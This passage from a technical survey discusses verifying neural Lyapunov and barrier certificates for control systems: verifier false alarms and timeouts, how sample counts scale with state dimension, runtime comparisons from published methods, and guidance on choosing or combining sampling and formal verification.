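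*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) notes that loose bounds cause a similar problem. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), one controller and barrier failed verification, then passed after further training with one of the margins raised from 0 to 0.01. The verifier used interval arithmetic and a piecewise linear approximation of the activation function, both of which introduce errors. The first barrier may have been invalid, or it may have been valid but with too little margin for the verifier to prove it.

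Timeouts are common even for valid functions. Yarbrough and colleagues took 13 Lyapunov functions that their own tool, Hyperlyve, had verified in less than two and a half minutes each, and ran two other verifiers on each one for up to an hour. α,β-CROWN timed out on five and Vibecheck on eight. The networks suit Hyperlyve's method, so the comparison is weak evidence about which tool is best in general, but it does show that a timeout is no evidence against a certificate.

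Two verifiers can also give different results for the same barrier because they check different claims. The obstacle-avoidance barriers in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* passed the paper's own check, which covers any controller that satisfies the barrier's conditions. One with 32 neurons failed in dReal under a fixed nominal controller, which may violate conditions that another controller could satisfy.

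The opposite mistake is to treat a search as a proof. An earlier version of Hyperlyve, by Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), used an optimiser that starts from samples to look for the worst state in each region. The paper calls the method sound and complete, but the optimiser is guaranteed to find the worst state only as the number of samples grows without limit. The later paper acknowledges this limitation and replaces the search with guaranteed bounds.

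### Telling a real violation from a false alarm

If the verifier returned a state, the engineer should evaluate the certificate conditions there directly. dReal returns a small box, so the engineer must pick a point in it and confirm that the condition applies there. In the pendulum example, the box touches the edge of the initial set, and a violation just outside that set would not show that the condition fails for any initial state. Exact fractions or interval arithmetic can rule out rounding error.

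If the condition fails at the chosen point, the certificate is invalid as stated, even if the violation is small. For example, V(x) = (x − 0.01)² is invalid because it rises at x = 0.005, although the rise is only 0.00003, far below the tolerance of 0.001 that Wooding and colleagues used with dReal. If the condition holds at the chosen point, it may still fail elsewhere in the box.

The next step is to search along the increasing gradient of the violation, starting from the reported state and from many random ones. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses gradients this way to turn a counterexample into a worse one, which is more useful for training. The search can also show whether a borderline state belongs to a larger violation.

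Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that a certificate is valid. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls the step from a failed search to a universal claim a logical gap. α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes to find a counterexample for the late robot-arm candidate, even though it ran a gradient search before computing bounds, and Vibecheck found none within the hour. An engineer who stopped α,β-CROWN after 50 minutes would have had an invalid function and no counterexample.

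If the search is inconclusive, the engineer can reduce δ, split the region further or allow more time. A real violation remains at every setting, while a false alarm caused by tolerance or loose bounds tends to disappear or move towards the equilibrium.

For alarms near the equilibrium, dividing the decrease by the squared distance often settles the matter. With V(x) = x² in the small system, this ratio is

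1 − (0.5 + 0.2x²)²,

which is at least 0.51 on all of [−1, 1], so the vanishing margin is no longer a problem. With V(x) = (x − 0.01)², the ratio is roughly 0.75 − 0.01/x and becomes negative for small positive x, which confirms a real violation. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* uses a related approach, with a separate bound for a neighbourhood of the origin and a solver for the shell around it.

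Without such an argument, the engineer can exclude a small ball around the equilibrium, but the certificate then no longer proves convergence. Yarbrough and colleagues report an excluded radius of 10⁻⁶ in their tool, about 10⁻⁴ in Fossil 2.0, about 10⁻² in LyZNet and about 0.1, after rescaling, in the two-stage method. If we exclude |x| < 0.02 for V(x) = (x − 0.01)², V decreases at all other states in [−1, 1]. Together with a separate check that no excluded state jumps far in one step, this proves that every run ends up between −0.02 and 0.04, but not that it approaches 0.

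If the verifier neither proves nor refutes the certificate, the engineer can still bound its violation probability by testing it on fresh random samples. The training set can't be used for this bound once it contains counterexamples from the verifier, because these are not random draws from the sampling distribution.

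## How cost grows with dimension and how to choose a method

A test with ε = β = 0.01 needs 459 fresh random samples, whatever the state dimension n. A sound verifier may finish in seconds when n = 2 and run for days when n = 6. The verifier needs more computation than the test because its conclusion covers every state in X, and the number of small balls needed to cover X grows exponentially with n.

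### One problem in two to ten dimensions

Let X be the unit cube in n dimensions. For ε = β = 0.01 and d = 10 decision variables, the simple scenario formula gives (2/0.01)(4.605 + 10), or 2,922 samples, for any n.

Now suppose that the conditions have to hold at every state, and that the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant L is 0.01. The covering argument uses the same formula, but ε must equal G(0.01), the probability that a uniform sample lands within 0.01 of a corner of the cube. Only a fraction 1/2ⁿ of a ball centred at a corner lies inside the cube. In two dimensions this gives

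G(0.01) = π × 0.01²/4 ≈ 7.85 × 10⁻⁵,

N = (2/G)(4.605 + 10) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁵.

In four dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume π²r⁴/2, so G is (π²/2) × 0.01⁴/16 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ and N is about 9.5 × 10⁹. In six dimensions, the volume is π³r⁶/6, so G is about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ and N is about 3.6 × 10¹⁴.

The table also includes two ways of covering the cube with fewer samples. Kanamori and Takeda test a fixed function on fresh samples. Mulagaleti and Del Prete give a cell width of 2r/√n for a grid, where r is the required distance to the nearest sample.

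| Dimension | Scenario program, ε = 0.01 | Covering with random samples | Covering test of a fixed function | Covering with a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,922 | 3.7 × 10⁵ | 5.9 × 10⁴ | 5,041 |
| 4 | 2,922 | 9.5 × 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| 6 | 2,922 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 5.7 × 10¹³ | 3.5 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 2,922 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²² |

At a million transitions per second, a simulator would fill the four-dimensional grid in under two minutes, the six-dimensional grid in 40 days, and the ten-dimensional grid in over 300 million years.

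Doubling the ratio of margin to L divides the covering counts by about 2ⁿ. In six dimensions, raising the ratio from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the grid to 13⁶, or 4.8 million transitions. An engineer with a six-dimensional system should therefore look for a tighter L or a template that allows a larger margin before collecting more data.

Other refinements reduce the number of samples much less. Mulagaleti and Del Prete reduced theirs by a factor of 10 to 19 in two dimensions by spacing samples further apart deep inside the safe set. For a round set in which their function h rises evenly from the centre to the edge, we estimate that their constants for a′ = 0.4 give a factor of about 10 in two dimensions and 16 in ten dimensions. Mulagaleti and Del Prete also suggest looking for a tighter statistical bound for the random version of their method. For a violation probability of 0.01 at 99% confidence,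 their present bound requires 1,238 samples and the binomial test requires 459, so using that test would reduce the number by a factor of 2.7. Samari and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Aminzadeh and colleagues that uses physical laws to leave out redundant samples, which may help more when such laws are available.

### What a dimension-free count hides

The scenario count stays at 2,922 only while d stays at 10. With a quartic template, going from two dimensions to ten raises d in the earlier barrier program from 18 to 1,004, and the scenario count from about 4,500 to about 202,000. This growth is far slower than in the covering columns, but only because the degree stays fixed. If the fixed template contains no valid certificate, the scenario program can't return one.

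The meaning of ε also changes with n. A violating set of small volume can be wide in high dimensions. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use the fact that a ball inside a set of volume v has a radius of at most

(v/Vₙ)^(1/n),

where Vₙ is the volume of the ball of radius 1. For v = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, this gives:

| Dimension | Largest radius of a violating ball | Share of the cube filled by its largest ball |
|---|---|---|
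| 2 | 0.006 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 31% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.25% |

In ten dimensions, a violating ball with a probability of about one in 8,000 can therefore be 0.74 wide in a cube of width 1. The bound ε = 0.01 is weaker still. The largest ball that fits in the cube fills only 0.25% of it, so the conditions could fail at every state within 0.5 of the centre without contradicting the bound. If the engineer wants to limit how wide a violation can be, the number of samples the scenario method needs still grows exponentially with dimension. Halving the permitted radius takes 2ⁿ times as many samples, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

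If the system's future initial states come from the sampling distribution, ε is the right measure of risk, and the width and shape of the violating set don't matter. But if the system usually starts near one particular state, a wide violating ball could contain all its usual starting points.

In the eight-dimensional example of Rickard and colleagues, the bound ε = 0.019 looks good but excludes little. The initial set is a cube with sides of 0.2. If initial states are uniform, the largest ball inside this cube has probability 0.016, so the bound would still hold if every trajectory starting within 0.1 of the centre were unsafe. The system is in fact safe from every initial state, but the 1,000 trajectories alone are not enough to show this.

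### The DC motor and a four-dimensional system

The earlier comparison on a two-dimensional DC motor was between Rickard and colleagues' compression method and the Lipschitz method of Nejati and colleagues. The compression method trained a small network with 21 weights. The sample counts are the same in both versions of the paper, but the times differ:

| | Lipschitz method | Compression method |
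|---|---|---|
| Data | 257,149 transitions | 1,000 trajectories |
| Time, preprint | 748.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Time, journal version | 307 s | 1.4 s |
| Conclusion, with 99% confidence | Safe from every initial state | A new trajectory is unsafe with probability at most 1% |

The compression method was about 830 times as fast as the Lipschitz method in Rickard and colleagues' preprint and 220 times as fast in the journal version. The preprint's time for the Lipschitz method has a standard deviation of 247 seconds over five runs, so neither ratio is precise.

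The motor is also an easy case for compression, since a bound of 0.01 from 1,000 trajectories corresponds to a compression set of only one or two trajectories. On the paper's linear test system, which is also two-dimensional, compression took hours because it had to discard many trajectories. The paper reports no run of the Lipschitz method on that system, so the comparison doesn't show that compression is always faster in two dimensions.

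Both versions of the paper omit a minus sign from the acceptance test, so the test as printed would accept the function B = 0. Anyone repeating the comparison can use the correct test from Samari and colleagues, which requires the optimal slack plus the Lipschitz term to be at most zero.

In four dimensions, the Lipschitz method gave no useful result. With 10¹⁹ samples, it guaranteed a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰. This is the confidence itself, not β, so the statement could be false in practically every repetition. The figure must come from the formula, since drawing that many samples at a million per second would take over 300,000 years. Even so many samples would be far too few. In a program with ten decision variables, for example, a confidence of 10⁻³⁰ would mean that 99% confidence requires about 4,000 times as many. The compression method used 1,000 trajectories and gave ε = 0.02039 with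 a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵.

This system has another problem that more samples would not solve. One of its equations contains the term 0.001√|x₁|, whose slope is infinite at x₁ = 0. If X includes states with x₁ = 0, the dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant and the theorem does not apply. Rickard and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants from data, but this is unlikely to reveal the problem because the term's slope exceeds 1 only when x₁ is within 0.00000025 of zero.

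### Bounds on cells against sampled states

Kong and colleagues provide the clearest runtime comparison, because they apply both of their methods to noisy systems of increasing dimension. Bound-based training uses cells of X, and scenario training uses random states. Most of the test systems are versions of geometric Brownian motion, a process with linear average motion and noise that grows with the state. Its equations can keep the same form as the dimension increases.

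| System | Bound-based training | Cells | Scenario, 10⁵ samples | Scenario, 10⁶ samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2D | 423 s | 9,227 | 2.7 s, ε = 0.00056 | 29.7 s, ε = 0.000056 |
| Brownian, 2D | 13.9 s | 607 | 9.5 s, ε = 0.0013 | 92.2 s, ε = 0.00013 |
| Brownian, 3D | 640 s | 7,319 | 9.4 s, ε = 0.0013 | 92.7 s, ε = 0.00013 |
| Brownian, 4D | 4,241 s | 61,228 | 2.8 s, ε = 0.00056 | 30.6 s, ε = 0.000056 |
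| Brownian, 5D | 114,282 s | 342,208 | 2.8 s, ε = 0.00056 | 30.7 s, ε = 0.000056 |
| Brownian, 10D | not run | – | 9.5 s, ε = 0.0013 | 94.2 s, ε = 0.00013 |

The time for bound-based training grows by a factor of about 8,200 from two to five dimensions, an average of about 20 per added dimension. The number of cells grows by a factor of 8 per dimension, so each cell also takes longer. Training time grows by a factor of 46 from two to three dimensions, 7 from three to four, and 27 from four to five. If the next factor falls in the same range, a six-dimensional version would take between nine days and two months.

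The scenario times show no such trend. The two-dimensional Brownian system takes as long as the ten-dimensional one, while the four- and five-dimensional systems are faster than both. The values of ε follow the same pattern. The sharper scenario bound gives 0.00056 for 18 decision variables and 0.0013 for about 66, which suggests that the networks' last hidden layers have 16 and 64 units. Network width therefore seems to determine both the time and ε, as the theory predicts.

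Bound-based training time also varies widely between systems of the same dimension. In two dimensions, the pendulum took 30 times as long as the Brownian system. In three dimensions, training a controller and certificate together took nearly four hours for the chaotic Lorenz system and 23 hours for the tilt-rotor aircraft. A method that uses more cells can also be faster. On the pendulum, an earlier method that trains first and verifies afterwards used five times as many cells as bound-based training but finished in 129 seconds, a third of the time. However, it ran out of memory on the three-dimensional Brownian system, where bound-based training succeeded.

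Kong and colleagues ran the two methods on different computers. The scenario programs used a single thread of an older processor, so the hardware does not explain their speed.

Scenario training also reports higher safety probabilities than bound-based training, but its guarantee is weaker, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge. Bound-based training stops at its target of 0.95, which holds for every initial state. Scenario training reports values from 0.997 to 0.999994, but they hold only if the conditions are also satisfied on the part of X where ε allows them to fail. In the ten-dimensional case, 10% of the samples come from the initial set, so ε = 0.00013 allows failures on 0.13% of that set. If the initial set is a cube sampled uniformly, those failures could fill a ball with a radius of 0.47 times the cube's side, which almost reaches the faces.

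### Choosing by what is known

Samari and colleagues recommend the scenario approach when independent samples are available and a small violation probability is acceptable. When no violation is acceptable, they recommend Lipschitz methods if a valid constant is known. They recommend methods based on structure when the engineer reliably knows the type of system. Their survey is about unknown dynamics, so the following table adds verification of a known formula. The table also distinguishes sampled states from sampled trajectories.

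| What the engineer has | Method | Conclusion | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula for the dynamics, with an error bound if it is only a model | Solver or bound propagation | Conditions hold at every state checked | Often a day or more from four dimensions upwards |
| A true L and restarts from any state | Grid | Conditions hold at every state | About four dimensions, more if the margin is large |
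| A complete dictionary and noise-free measurements | One sufficiently varied run | Conditions hold at every state | Wrong if the dictionary lacks a term |
| A kernel and a true bound on the norm | Gaussian process | Conditions hold wherever the tightened test passes, with a confidence level | The norm is rarely known |
| Restarts from random initial states | Direct test, or training and validation on trajectories | Most new runs are safe | Same horizon and initial distribution only |
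| Restarts from random states in X | Scenario program | Conditions hold at most states | No general bound on unsafe runs |

A log of one run, with no other knowledge, supports none of these conclusions.

The choice of method should depend on what the engineer needs to conclude. Testing trajectories directly is enough to estimate how often runs fail. If an operator or a controller will use the barrier or Lyapunov function itself, training it and then running a validation test is the simplest option in any dimension. A grid or a verifier is worth the extra computation only when the claim must cover every state.

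On physical equipment, the number of restarts usually determines which method is practical. Suppose a machine has four state variables and each restart takes a minute. Then 459 short trajectories take less than eight hours and 2,922 transitions take two days, but the four-dimensional grid from the first table would take 190 years. With noise, the grid needs hundreds or thousands of repeated transitions from each state, while a test on whole trajectories needs no more data than before.

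A simulator is easy to restart, but an engineer who can read its code may already have the formula that a verifier requires. In two or three dimensions, it makes sense to try the verifier first. Sampling is the better choice when the code contains collisions, lookup tables or a library that nobody can inspect.

A system's structure can remove the dependence on dimension. Samari and colleagues discuss monotone systems, in which raising some coordinates of the state never lowers any coordinate of the next state. Rooms that exchange heat usually behave this way, because warming one room does not cool another. Suppose there is no noise, every room starts between 17 °C and 20 °C, and temperatures above 29 °C are unsafe. The engineer starts all the rooms at 20 °C and records one run. If no room exceeds 29 °C in that run, none will from any other permitted start over the same period, because every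 other run stays at or below the recorded one. One run is enough for any number of rooms, and the method doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

A large network can also be split into parts, each with its own certificate. These certificates can be combined into one for the whole network only if the connections between the parts are weak enough. For example, a ten-dimensional network might consist of five parts, each with two state variables and one incoming signal. At the same ratio of margin to L, a grid over the three variables of one part has 87³ points, so the five grids need about 3.3 million transitions instead of 10²².

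### Combining sampling with verification

Sampling can find a candidate with little computation, and a verifier can then check it. When a formula is available, the engineer can evaluate the conditions at a million random states before running the verifier, which takes seconds for a small network. A candidate that violates the conditions at more than five in a million states has less than a 1% chance of passing this test. The verifier, which can take hours, then runs only on candidates with rare violations or none, and the engineer adds any counterexample it finds to the training data. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use the same loop with a Lipschitz check as the verifier, and restart training from the previous solution to reduce the work of each repair.

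The engineer can also split the conditions between methods, proving the ones that involve only states and using samples only for the successor condition. Samari and colleagues require this split when a Lipschitz method uses random samples.

A third combination tests the start of each run and verifies the rest, so the guarantee doesn't end at a fixed horizon as it does with trajectory tests alone. Suppose the engineer has a good model near the equilibrium and a bound on its error. A verifier proves that once the real system enters a small set S of safe states around the equilibrium, it never leaves. The engineer then records 459 runs from random initial states and checks that each reaches S within 100 steps without becoming unsafe. If all of them do, then with 99% confidence at least 99% of new runs will too, and those runs will stay safe forever. The number of runs does not depend on the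 dimension, and the verifier has to cover only S, where the model is most accurate and a quadratic function may be enough. This approach would correctly fail on the halving system, because a valid error bound near 0.4 has to include the jump to 0.95.
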